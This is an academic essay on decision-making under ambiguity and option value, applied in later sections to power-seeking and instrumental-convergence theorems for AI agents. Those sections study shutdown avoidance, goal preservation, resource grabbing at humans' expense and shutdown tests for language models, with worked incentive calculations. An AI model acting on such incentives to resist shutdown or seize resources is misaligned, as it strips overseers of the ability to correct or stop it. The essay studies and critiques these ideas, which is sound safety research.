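A modeller who knows that some failures are rare can use that knowledge without settling on exact probabilities. In a robust MDP, each action in each state has a set of possible probability distributions over the next state, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case value. According to *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021), the standard theory comes from papers that Garud Iyengar, and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published in 2005. Its central equation is

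v(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × min over P in U(s, a) of the sum over next states s′ of P(s′) × v(s′)],

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and U(s, a) is the set of possible distributions. An ordinary MDP has the same equation with only one distribution in each set.

The guaranteed option set is an extreme case. Suppose reaching g is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and U(s, a) contains every distribution over the action's possible results. The worst distribution then puts all its weight on the worst result. The solution is v(s) = γ^k if the backward procedure adds s in round k, and v(s) = 0 if it never adds s.

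With a finite horizon, a modeller can set γ to 1 and apply the equation T times, starting from the final step. With an infinite horizon, the modeller goes back to discounting. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that if γ is below 1, applying the right-hand side to any two candidate solutions shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its former size. Repeating this leads to the same solution from any starting guess. At γ = 1 there may be many solutions. For example, if an agent can either stay at an unrewarding hub or go to an outcome worth 1, the equation for the hub is v = max(v, 1), which every number from 1 upwards satisfies.

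The equation also requires rectangularity, which means that the worst distribution in one place doesn't restrict what can happen in another. Under state-action rectangularity, the worst distribution can occur for every state and action at once. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) explains that this lets one solve for the worst case separately for each state and action. A weaker version, state rectangularity, allows links between the actions in one state but not between states.

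Assuming rectangularity can discard facts that make an option secure. Suppose the agent knows that exactly one of two roads to B is closed, and that trying the closed one returns it to the hub. It can force B within two steps by trying one road and then, if necessary, the other. But if the model treats the hub as a single state and lets either road be closed on any attempt, the agent can't force B. The modeller can fix this by recording in the state which roads the agent has tried, although this makes the model larger.

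In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, each of which leads to either a good place or a bad one and then back to the start. Each visit to the good place is worth 1. With γ = 0.9, the best value the agent can guarantee depends heavily on how the two actions are linked.

| What the agent knows | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|
| One action always works, the other never does | 4.29 |
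| One action works with an unknown fixed probability p, the other with 1 − p | 2.37 |
| Either action may fail, whatever the other does | 0 |

In the first row, the agent chooses its first action by tossing a coin and then repeats whichever action that try showed to be right. In the second row, p might be 1/2, so there might be nothing to learn, and the agent can then do no better than toss a coin every time. In the third row, both actions might always fail. An agent with only one of the two actions could not guarantee itself anything in any row, so the second action is worth 4.29, 2.37 or 0, depending on what the modeller allows the environment to do. Allowing more possibilities can thus remove the value of learning, and then the value of the second action too.

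Modellers accept rectangularity partly because problems are hard to solve without it. Grand-Clément proves that without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. When the modeller builds the sets from data, the guarantee can also have a probability attached. If a set has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true distributions, the agent has at least a 95 per cent chance of getting the guaranteed value.

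### Choosing with a set of distributions

Economists also use sets of distributions to model choice under ambiguity. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 green balls, and another holds 100 red and green balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they are betting on. No single probability for the second urn explains this, because at least one colour must have a probability of 1/2 or more in that urn.

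Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that allows this preference. Under maxmin expected utility, the value of an act f is

V(f) = min over distributions Q in a set 𝒬 of the expected utility of f under Q.

This rule is ordinary expected utility if 𝒬 contains a single distribution, and Wald's maximin rule if 𝒬 contains every distribution. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, explain which axioms produce the rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened the independence axiom, under which mixing two acts with a third never changes which one a person prefers. They also required that if a person is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either, because mixing can hedge against ambiguity. Bariletto and colleagues note that a larger set can represent either less information or more caution.

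In the example with actions a and b, suppose the probability that a leads to X is between 0.3 and 0.7. Judging by the worst case, an agent that wants g1 or g3 values a at 0.3, and one that wants g2 values it at 1. The average over the three goals is about 0.53, compared with 2/3 for b. Averaging over the goals before taking the worst case would raise the value of a to 2/3, because the odds that are bad for g1 are good for g3. Taking the worst case first better describes an agent that knows its own goal, since it cares only about the odds that are bad for that goal.

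Truman Bewley's unanimity rule uses the same set of distributions but ranks fewer pairs of acts. An act f is at least as good as g only if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. The rule therefore doesn't rank a 0.3 to 0.7 chance of success against a known 0.6 chance. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) compares Bewley's rule with the opposite rule, which requires only one distribution under which f is at least as good. The opposite rule ranks every pair, but unlike Bewley's, it isn't transitive. For example, under the opposite rule a known 0.4 chance is at least as good as the ambiguous chance, and the ambiguous chance is at least as good as a known 0.65 chance, but 0.4 isn't at least as good as 0.65.

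### When an agent pays to have fewer options

An agent that follows maxmin expected utility may foresee that it will later abandon its plan. Suppose the agent at the start of the original fork knows that the roads from the hub are in one of three conditions.

| Condition | Road to B | Road to C | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | closed | open | 1/3 |
| 2 | open | closed | q |
| 3 | open | open | 2/3 − q |

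The agent knows that conditions 2 and 3 have a total probability of 2/3, but q could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Reaching B or C is worth 1, finding the chosen road closed is worth 0, and A is worth 0.6 for certain. This is a version of another of Ellsberg's examples, which uses an urn with balls of three colours.

The road to B is open with probability 2/3 whatever q is, so waiting and then going to B is worth 2/3. The road to C is open with probability 1 − q, so waiting and then going to C is worth only 1/3 in the worst case. Before the agent sets out, its best plan is to wait and then go to B.

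Now suppose that at the hub the agent will learn whether one of the roads is closed, but not which. If both are open, it succeeds either way. If one is closed, the agent updates each of its distributions in the usual way, and the probability that C's road is the open one becomes

(1/3) / (1/3 + q),

which lies between 1/3 and 1. The probability for B's road therefore lies between 0 and 2/3. C now has the better worst case, so the agent goes to C. Judged from the start, this behaviour is worth just 1/3, because it succeeds only in conditions 1 and 3.

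| Situation at the hub | Choice if one road is closed | Value of waiting, judged from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Both roads, no news | B | 2/3 |
| Both roads, with news | C | 1/3 |
| Only the road to B, with news | B | 2/3 |

An agent that foresees this commits to A, which is worth 0.6. It would prefer to wait if somebody removed the road to C or kept the news from the agent, and it would give up to about 0.07 in value for either change. Letting the agent toss a coin at the hub doesn't solve the problem, because that raises the value of waiting to only 1/2, which is still less than 0.6.

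An agent with a single value of q would never pay for this, because Good's theorem applies to it. Free news and a spare road can both harm the ambiguity-averse agent, even though it has no opponent, choosing takes no time or effort, and its goal doesn't change. This is a serious problem for any definition that uses maxmin expected utility to value open options, because the agent may prefer the position with fewer options.

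The problem arises because the distributions are linked. When q is high, one road is probably closed and it is probably C's, and when q is low, both roads are probably open. The agent's plan to go to B uses this link to hedge, since B's chances in conditions 2 and 3 always add up to 2/3, until the news removes that hedge. Grand-Clément describes a similar case in a robust MDP where one unknown probability affects two states. An agent that is equally likely to start in either state can guarantee itself 1/4 by planning to toss a coin in one of them. Once it is in that state, however, a safe action has the better worst case, and always switching to that action would reduce the advance guarantee to 0.

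### Ways to prevent reversals

One repair is to require the set of distributions to be rectangular, as in a robust MDP. Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, do this with a recursive form of maxmin expected utility. At each date, the agent has a set of distributions for the next step only, and it values a plan by working backwards through the worst case at each step. It then has no reason to depart from its plan. Miao and Wang report that Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider axiomatized this form. Epstein and Schneider also proved that an agent starting from one set of distributions over whole histories stays consistent only if that set meets an added restriction.

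In the example with the roads, the restriction means combining every possible probability that a road is closed with every possible probability that C's road is the open one. Both probabilities range from 1/3 to 1. In the original set, their product was always 1/3, the known probability of condition 1, but in the new set it can be anything from 1/9 to 1. Because condition 1 could be certain, planning to go to B is now worth 0, while planning to go to C is still worth 1/3. The agent no longer wants anyone to close the road to C, and it commits to A as before.

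The conflict disappears because the agent stops using something it knew. This is reasonable if the uncertainty at each step is separate, for example if unrelated events decide whether any road is closed and which one it is, but not if the agent has good evidence that condition 1 has a probability of 1/3. The right set of initial beliefs also depends on the order in which news will arrive, so a modeller who changes the timing of the news has to change those beliefs too.

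The other standard fix keeps the distributions unchanged and has the agent predict its later choices and plan around them, as with minimax regret. This produces consistent behaviour and uses all the agent's knowledge, but the agent still commits to A or pays to close a road. The value of a position then depends on what the agent is predicted to do as well as on what it could do. Kreps's condition that a larger menu is never worse also fails, which is a serious drawback in a definition of option-preservation.

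Bewley's rule gives a different result. Before the news, waiting and going to B is better than A under every value of q. After the bad news, B is better than C under some values of q and worse under others, so the rule ranks neither above the other. Bewley added an assumption of inertia: people keep to their current plan unless an alternative is better under every distribution. An agent whose current plan is to go to B therefore goes there, and neither the news nor the road to C harms it. But this prediction depends on which plan counts as current, and the rule leaves many other choices undetermined.

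Changing the rule so that it ranks more pairs of acts can bring the reversal back. Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024) argue in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* that Bewley's rule is too demanding for many comparisons, such as judging which of several young basketball players is the most promising. They propose ranking one act above another if both its worst-case and its best-case expected utility are higher. After the bad news, C's chance of success ranges from 1/3 to 1 and B's from 0 to 2/3, so their rule ranks C above B, and the agent drops its plan.

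### When ambiguity delays commitment and when it hastens it

Work on irreversible investment tests these ideas on a firm's choice between committing now and waiting to decide later, which is much like the fork. *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2007) finds that a cautious firm waits, even though ambiguity makes the opportunity to wait less valuable.

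In their simplest model, a firm owns a patent and can build a factory now or in the next period, when there will be either a boom or a slump. Suppose the interest rate is zero and the factory costs 100. If built now, it earns 40 in this period, then 150 in a boom or 50 in a slump. If the firm waits, it builds only in a boom.

| Lowest probability of a boom | Build now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 25 |
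| 0.1 | 0 | 5 |

If the firm knows that the probability of a boom is 0.5, it builds at once. If it thinks the probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, it uses 0.1 and waits. The lower probability reduces the value of both building now and waiting. Building now loses more value because a firm that has built is exposed to the whole difference between boom and slump, while a firm that waits is exposed only to the difference between a profit of 50 and no factory. Nishimura and Ozaki contrast this with an increase in ordinary risk, meaning a wider spread of profits with known probabilities. Greater risk also encourages waiting, but by making the unused patent more valuable. They obtain the same contrast in a continuous-time model in which profits fluctuate around a trend and the cautious firm assumes the lowest plausible growth rate.

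Miao and Wang (2011) begin with an example in which uncertainty about the odds leads an investor to invest sooner instead of waiting. A project costs 145 and is worth 100 today, and its value rises or falls by half in each of the next two periods. The investor multiplies payoffs by 0.2 for each period of delay. After one rise the project is worth 150, so investing then yields 5. Investing after a second rise would yield 80. At even odds, waiting is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 80 = 8, so the investor waits. If the probability of a rise might be as low as 1/4, and the investor assumes that worst case, waiting is worth only 4, so the investor invests after the first rise.

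The difference comes from whether the payoff is still uncertain after investing. Miao and Wang's investor receives a known sum on investing, so only waiting involves ambiguity. Nishimura and Ozaki's firm receives a stream of uncertain profits, so ambiguity makes committing less attractive too. Miao and Wang derive both effects from one model, which they also use to explain Nishimura and Ozaki's earlier finding that ambiguity makes job seekers accept offers sooner.

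Their formulas show how quickly the two cases diverge. Suppose a new number is drawn each period from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. One project costs 0.5 and pays the current period's number once. Another costs 5 and pays the current number and every later one. In both cases, the investor gives weight ε to the possibility that the numbers come from some other, unknown distribution.

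| ε | Smallest number at which the investor commits, single payment | Smallest number, stream of payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | never commits |
| 1 | 0.50 | never commits |

For the single payment, ambiguity gradually removes the reason to wait. At ε = 1 the investor takes any payment that covers the cost, because in the worst case no better one will ever arrive. For the stream, ambiguity also lowers the value of waiting, but it lowers the project's value faster, and once ε is above about 0.11 no number is high enough to justify investing.

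The same reasoning applies to a firm deciding whether to close. If it knows what it could earn elsewhere, ambiguity about its own business makes it close sooner. If it is also unsure about its prospects elsewhere, it may stay open longer, and the net effect depends on which ambiguity is greater. In the fork, an ambiguity-averse agent will likewise commit to A more readily if A's value is known and the hub's outcomes are ambiguous, and less readily if only A's value is ambiguous. Aversion to ambiguity therefore does not always favor keeping options open.

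Some evidence from real decisions fits the case of a known payment. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options*, Izhakian and Yermack studied when executives exercised options to buy their company's shares. Executives held their options longer when the share price was more volatile, but were more likely to exercise early when the probabilities of future prices were more ambiguous. An executive who exercises and sells at once receives a known sum, while one who waits depends on a future price whose probabilities are unclear.

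## Testing whether a definition predicts what agents do

Izhakian and Yermack could compare a prediction about ambiguity with what executives had actually done. An observer who faces an artificial agent with an unknown goal usually has no such record. To get from "this position has more options" to "this agent will keep them", the observer needs at least four further claims:

- The extra options help with the goal that the agent has.
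- Training tends to produce goals of that kind.
- The agent chooses well enough to act on its goal.
- The options are worth what the agent must give up to keep them.

### From useful to pursued

Thorstad separates three claims that are often conflated in discussions of instrumental convergence. Goal realization is the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that these agents would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. In stating the thesis, Bostrom moves from goal realization to goal pursuit with the single word "implying".

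Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In the earlier example of the two budgets, the large budget raises the chance of success by 0.2 for an agent that wants only outcome A. Suppose taking the large budget also harms somebody, and the agent counts this harm as a loss of d. The agent then takes the large budget only if d is less than 0.2, and the ranking of the two budgets contains no information about d. If the modeller includes the harm in the outcomes instead, the large budget no longer offers everything that the small one does, so the ranking no longer applies.

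How much power an agent seeks matters, as well as whether it seeks power at all. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give at least modest weight to the welfare of people in other countries.

The best reply is that the argument for risk doesn't rely on usefulness alone. Tarsney adds the premises that high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal and that developers can't be very confident before deployment that training has removed a default tendency. He writes that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. This is a fair answer to someone who demands proof that agents will seek power. But Tarsney doesn't defend the two premises, and he is unsure how hard alignment will be.

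### Resources in places the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to derive behaviour from a model of resources several years before Turner and colleagues published their theorems. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the universe consists of a finite number of regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. That action and the region's present state determine its next state, and also which resources the agent gets back. The agent's utility is a sum over the final states of the regions:

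U = u₁(final state of region 1) + … + uₙ(final state of region n).

The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term in its utility function is the same whatever happens there. Suppose the agent has a plan that leaves such a region alone, and the region contains what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a series of actions that returns all the resources it uses and at some point yields new ones. If the plan leaves enough resources idle to start the series, the agent can add it without disturbing any other region. Adding it can't lower the agent's utility, because the agent is indifferent to the region, and will raise it if the new resources make a better plan possible elsewhere.

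Suppose an agent wants factories in one region, and clearing a forest in another would yield 5 units of energy, each worth 1 when used in the factories. The agent clears the forest if it is indifferent to it or values it standing at 3, but not if it values it at 8. Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw the same conclusion about regions where people live: a powerful agent has no reason to leave them alone unless it values their state, and even then they aren't necessarily safe. The agent trades with others only as long as it gains more from trade than from force.

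The model assumes that the agent finds the best plan and that regions affect each other only through the agent's resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that this separation is not entirely realistic. The model doesn't require probabilities over goals, a discount rate or an infinite horizon. Because utility is a sum with one term per region, the model also excludes agents that want two regions to match. Their example of a "cheap lunch", solar panels that use energy now and return it later, doesn't quite fit their definition, which requires every step to return whatever it used.

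Thorstad (2024) objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that a result like this concerns familiar trade-offs between values and doesn't depend on instrumental convergence. The forest example supports his objection, because whether the agent clears the forest depends on whether it values the forest at 3 or 8, and the theorem doesn't determine that value.

### Agents with randomly chosen desires

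Gallow asks which choices an agent's values would probably favour, without specifying those values. His model gives each "world", meaning a complete way that things could turn out, a number for how much the agent wants it. He draws these numbers independently from distributions that are symmetric around a common average.

In a one-off choice between two actions, such an agent is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. Differences appear with three or more. An action's expected utility is a weighted average of the numbers for the worlds it might lead to, and an average of several draws varies less than a single draw. If the draws come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of action a has a standard deviation of

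σ × √(the sum over worlds w of P(w | a)²).

This spread is σ for an action that is certain to lead to one world, and σ/2 for an action that is equally likely to lead to any of four. The wider the spread, the more likely the action is to be either the best or the worst option. The agent is therefore mildly biased towards actions that leave less to chance. If one action is certain and two others could each lead to any of four worlds with equal probability, the agent picks the certain one about 40 per cent of the time and each of the others about 30 per cent. Gallow also proves that in a choice between n actions, the agent picks each with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is a quarter when n is 3.

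A second bias favours actions that allow more choices later. Suppose the agent is offered n prizes, one a day, and each day before the last it can take that day's prize or wait for the next. If all the prizes have the same distribution, it waits on the first day with probability (n − 1)/n. This probability is two thirds with three prizes, as in the fork, and nine tenths with ten.

Gallow's third bias favours keeping one's present desires. In his example, an agent can keep its desires and then choose X or Y, or change them in a way that will make it choose Y. Worlds count as different if they differ in whether the agent changed its desires, so the agent can reach two worlds by keeping its desires and one by changing them. If the values the agent assigns to the three worlds all come from the same continuous distribution, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3. This example has the same structure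 as the fork, so the bias here comes from the number of reachable worlds and not from anything special about desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, Gallow's calculation shows only what an agent would do if it judged the change by its current desires.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement. Much of this follows from his treating outcomes as worlds that include what the agent did. He does so because an agent that wants to calculate digits of π may also want not to interrupt the calculation. Two different actions therefore never lead to the same world, so inclusion never ranks one action above another, and only the number of worlds and the spread of probabilities matter. Tarsney could rank survival above destruction by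 inclusion only because the two can end in the same outcome in his model.

These two considerations can conflict when the agent could gain power. More resources make more plans possible, which raises the chance that the agent's favourite plan involves acquiring them. But Gallow argues that such plans tend to be less predictable, which lowers that chance.

He also distinguishes actions that may lead to more choices from actions that guarantee them. For example, an agent might choose between ending a game safely and playing a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. It faces the same choice again each time it survives, for at most five rounds. The agent has six possible plans, since it can stop before any one of the five rounds or play all five. Five of these plans begin with pulling the trigger. If the agent fixes its plan in advance and each plan is equally likely to be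 its favourite, it pulls the trigger with probability 5/6. The true probability is somewhat lower because the longer plans depend more on chance, but the agent's behaviour still does not resemble an instinct for self-preservation.

A commenter on Gallow's draft thought the examples were too simple to contain power-seeking. The commenter proposed a world with a million time steps, a state made up of a thousand numbers and a random utility function, and expected most agents there to gather technology and resources early. Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would dominate in that world, and neither worked the example through. Another reader questioned the assumption that values are drawn independently, since worlds that share features should have related values. This is another case of the grain-of-sand problem, and correlated values could change the strength of every bias Gallow reports.

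In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) answers Gallow without using a distribution over desires. If a goal takes time to achieve, being stopped early makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. Suppose a project takes ten steps and overseers have a 1 per cent chance of ending it at each step. The project survives with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, so removing the risk is worth up to a tenth of the project's value to the agent. Clark concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to predict what an agent will do.

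The argument also assumes that the agent treats its goal as settled and expects no benefit from correction. Suppose instead that the agent thinks its plan has a 20 per cent chance of containing a fatal mistake, which the overseers would notice and repair. It succeeds with probability 0.80 without them and about 0.90 with them, so it should protect their power to intervene. As at the fork's hub, the value comes from learning something before it is too late to act on it, but here the overseers hold the option instead of the agent.

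### What a count of goals leaves out

Thorstad mainly criticizes the theorem of Turner and colleagues, which counts relabelled goals. Thorstad first objects that the theorem's most striking application concerns avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe needs agents that set out to disempower humanity. A tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why people couldn't easily stop such an agent, but not why it would try to disempower them. Turner and colleagues connected the two with a conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

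The objection shows that the theorem is not a complete argument for catastrophe, but it is weaker against the theorem as an account of option-preservation, because an agent that resists shutdown is already keeping its own options open to the detriment of its designers.

Thorstad next proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep in different ways, from which the agent can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most relabelled goals favour entering it. Suppose there are two ordinary final states and k Dreamland states, all with independent rewards from the same distribution. An agent that maximises average reward enters Dreamland with probability k/(k + 2). This is 1/3 when k is 1, as with an ordinary shutdown state, and 0.98 when k is 98.

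Defenders of the theorem can accept this, in which case designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally, so the probability stays at 1/3 no matter how many there are. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, but points out that it gives up the counting argument.

A defender who gives up the bare count can still make the weaker claim that the alternatives to shutdown differ in ways that goals are often about. More of the goals that people train into machines depend on whether the coffee arrives than on which sheep comes next. Turner made a similar reply about logs of past actions. Both replies base the prediction on a view about which goals are likely.

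Thorstad's last objection is that relabelling doesn't correspond to anything in an agent's psychology or development. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most relabellings favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

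A simple formula shows what is in dispute. Suppose that n relabelled versions of a goal favour avoiding shutdown for every one that favours accepting it, and that training makes each accepting version w times as likely as each avoiding version. The probability that the agent avoids shutdown is then

n / (n + w).

| | w = 1 | w = 9 | w = 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| n = 999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

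The theorem concerns n. Thorstad in effect argues that w will be very large, because a capable system trained on reasonable data should learn that accepting shutdown is better than disempowering humanity. People who think alignment is hard expect w to be smaller, or at least hard to know before deployment. A large n makes the designers' task harder if training shifts the odds by only a fixed factor. But if adding more bad alternatives doesn't make bad goals more likely, as with Thorstad and the old lady, then w grows with n and we learn nothing from n.

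### Agents that don't optimise

The early theorems assume that the agent finds the best policy. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), replace this assumption with a condition on how decisions change when the settings change. The settings might be a utility function, a reward function for training or a number. A decision rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some relabelling turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second. If n relabellings do this and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings favour the second set as favour the first.

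The simplest example is a game of Pac-Man with three possible endings. Going left means death, while going right lets the player finish with either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the endings in six ways.

| How the agent chooses an ending | Survival more likely | Death more likely | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
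| Probability proportional to e^utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| At random among endings worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| At random among all three | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always death | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The fourth row describes a satisficer, an agent that accepts anything good enough. Its four ties don't count, so it still meets the definition of "most". Changing the utilities can't redirect the rule in the last row, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

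The second and fifth rows show that the result no longer depends on instrumental reasoning. An agent that always picks the worst ending survives as often as one that picks the best, and an agent that picks at random has no reason to keep anything open. They survive because two of the three endings require survival. The result for the random agent holds only if it chooses between endings. If it chose its first move at random instead, it would go left half the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

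The same ambiguity matters in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player starts on a platform above a ladder. Only one of the player's five possible first moves is to climb down. If an agent's settings assign a value to each move and it chooses the move with the highest value, at least four times as many settings lead it to choose another move as to climb down. But if every other move leads to death, an agent whose settings assign values to later outcomes would usually climb down. These predictions contradict each other, and a modeller can choose between them only by knowing whether the agent's settings assign values to moves or to later outcomes.

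Retargetability can also fail because an agent isn't capable enough. Turner and Tadepalli report that DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the game's first room under any of the reward settings they consider, which give fixed rewards for items collected. Changing these rewards therefore can't redirect it to other rooms. An algorithm that can find a sword a few rooms away, however, will get it if swords are worth more than keys. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since people want methods that can teach many different tasks. This is plausible, and it gives one reason why weak systems might show no tendency to keep options open while stronger ones do. It doesn't show which reward settings designers will choose.

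### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) narrow the range of goals to those that training could have produced. They call a reward function training-compatible if the trained agent's actions are optimal under it in every state the agent visited during training. They assume the agent has learned one of these functions, chosen uniformly at random, and place it in a new situation where one action shuts it down.

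The proof swaps rewards among states that the agent never visited in training. Suppose shutdown is optimal under some compatible goal. In this model, the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can return repeatedly to some of the other states. If the discounted number of visits to one of those states exceeds 1, swapping its reward with shutdown's makes avoiding shutdown better. With n such states, there are n different swaps. So, ignoring ties, avoiding shutdown is better under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each group of relabelled compatible goals.

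The discount rate determines which states count. If the agent reaches a state after k steps and can then stay there, the discounted number of visits is γᵏ⁻¹/(1 − γ). This is greater than 1 for any state within 22 steps when γ = 0.9, but only for states one step away when γ = 0.5.

Krakovna and Kramar's result also depends on their assumption that rewards are never negative. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step for staying in a state, and a single reward of 1 for shutting down. At γ = 0.9, staying is worth 10 and shutdown 1. If we subtract 2 from every reward, staying is worth −10 and shutdown −1, so the agent shuts itself down. In the model that Turner and colleagues use, the agent keeps receiving the shutdown state's reward forever, so subtracting a constant doesn't change what the agent does. The prediction can therefore reverse depending on whether the modeller has shutdown end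 the rewards or repeat one of them.

The proof also assumes that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training, and that nothing it could have done in training would have led to the new states. If an action that the agent declined in training would have led to a new state, raising that state's reward in the swap might have made the declined action better, and the goal would no longer be compatible with training.

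The uniform draw is the largest assumption. It sets w to 1 in the formula above, at least for goals that differ only in states the agent has never seen. But training might be much more likely to produce goals that are simple, or that extend what it rewarded in familiar situations. Turner and Tadepalli note the more basic problem that a reward signal changes a network's behaviour without ensuring that the network will try to obtain reward in new situations. The assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar would like others to relax include that the agent learns a goal and that this goal is randomly selected.

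### Agents with no preference about how long they last

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed agents for which the prediction should fail by design. They have preferences between trajectories, or complete courses of events, of equal length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent, because an indifferent agent would switch to the shorter trajectory if it became slightly better, while an agent with no preference may still have none. No single utility function can therefore represent what such an agent wants.

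Suppose an agent can allow people to decide whether to shut it down early, or spend some resources on making shutdown less likely.

| Action | Result if shut down early | Result if it runs to the end | Chance of running to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Resist | 4 | 9 | 0.9 |

An agent that maximises expected utility resists shutdown, because resisting is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.5 and allowing it is worth only 7.5. An agent of Thornley's kind compares the two actions separately at each trajectory length, 5 with 4 and 10 with 9. It allows the shutdown if it also rejects any action that gives it less utility than another at every length. It needs that extra rule because preferences between trajectories of equal length don't determine which action to choose when an action changes the probability of each length. If resisting didn't reduce utility at either length,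 the comparison would give the agent no reason to choose one action over the other.

Such an agent can still keep other options open. If every path through the fork lasts equally long, it waits when it wants B or C, just as an ordinary agent does. Only the options that consist in lasting longer stop affecting its choices. Clark accepts that the argument about overseers doesn't cover an agent with incomplete preferences of this kind, since it applies only to agents that can compare any two outcomes. Of the four claims listed above, Thornley's proposal targets the one about the goals that training produces, so its success depends on whether developers can train such preferences and make them last.

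### What behaviour can show

Most of these results are mathematical, and evidence from trained agents bears on them only indirectly. Krakovna and Kramar use the example of CoinRun, a game in which Lauro Langosco and co-workers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is good evidence that correct rewards can be consistent with more than one goal. It doesn't test any definition of option-preservation, because neither goal involved how many futures the agent could reach.

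Thorstad describes a related experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. It had apparently come to want the keys for their own sake. But an observer could easily conclude that it was keeping its options open, because each key could open a chest and would therefore raise a count of reachable outcomes. To tell the two explanations apart, a test has to continue until the agent has a chance to use what it saved.

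Thorstad's evidence about language models, however, counts against the picture of a machine that takes a badly worded goal literally. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about action, because a model's answer about an imaginary plan may differ from what it does when it has tools, a task and something to lose. Clark, writing in August 2026, still treats it as an open empirical question whether trained frontier systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

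Even a direct test of shutdown would need careful controls. Suppose testers give a language model ten problems and warn it that the computer will shut down after the fifth. If the model disables the shutdown, it may be protecting its ability to act later, trying to finish the problems, or treating the instruction to finish them as more important than the warning. The testers can check by stating which instruction takes priority, and by repeating the test when no problems remain. An agent that protects its options for their own sake should still disable the shutdown, while one that is only trying to finish its work should not.

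Separating the definitions would take further variations.

| What the testers change | What a change in behaviour would measure |
|---|---|
| The number of reachable outcomes, when the extra ones don't help with the task | a preference for the number of options itself |
| Whether the extra outcomes help with the task | the value of options to a known goal |
| Whether the agent will learn something before its final choice | option value in the economists' sense |
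| The number of steps before the options become usable | patience, or the effective discount rate |
| Whether the loss is permanent or the agent can undo it | sensitivity to irreversibility |
| What the agent must give up to keep its options | how strong the tendency is |

A plain choice between shutdown and continued operation can't distinguish between these definitions, because counts, empowerment, POWER and Tarsney's inclusion relation all normally favour continuing. A more informative test would offer a choice where their predictions differ, such as one between an action that leads to a million trivially different endings and an action that leads to two endings the agent has reason to tell apart.
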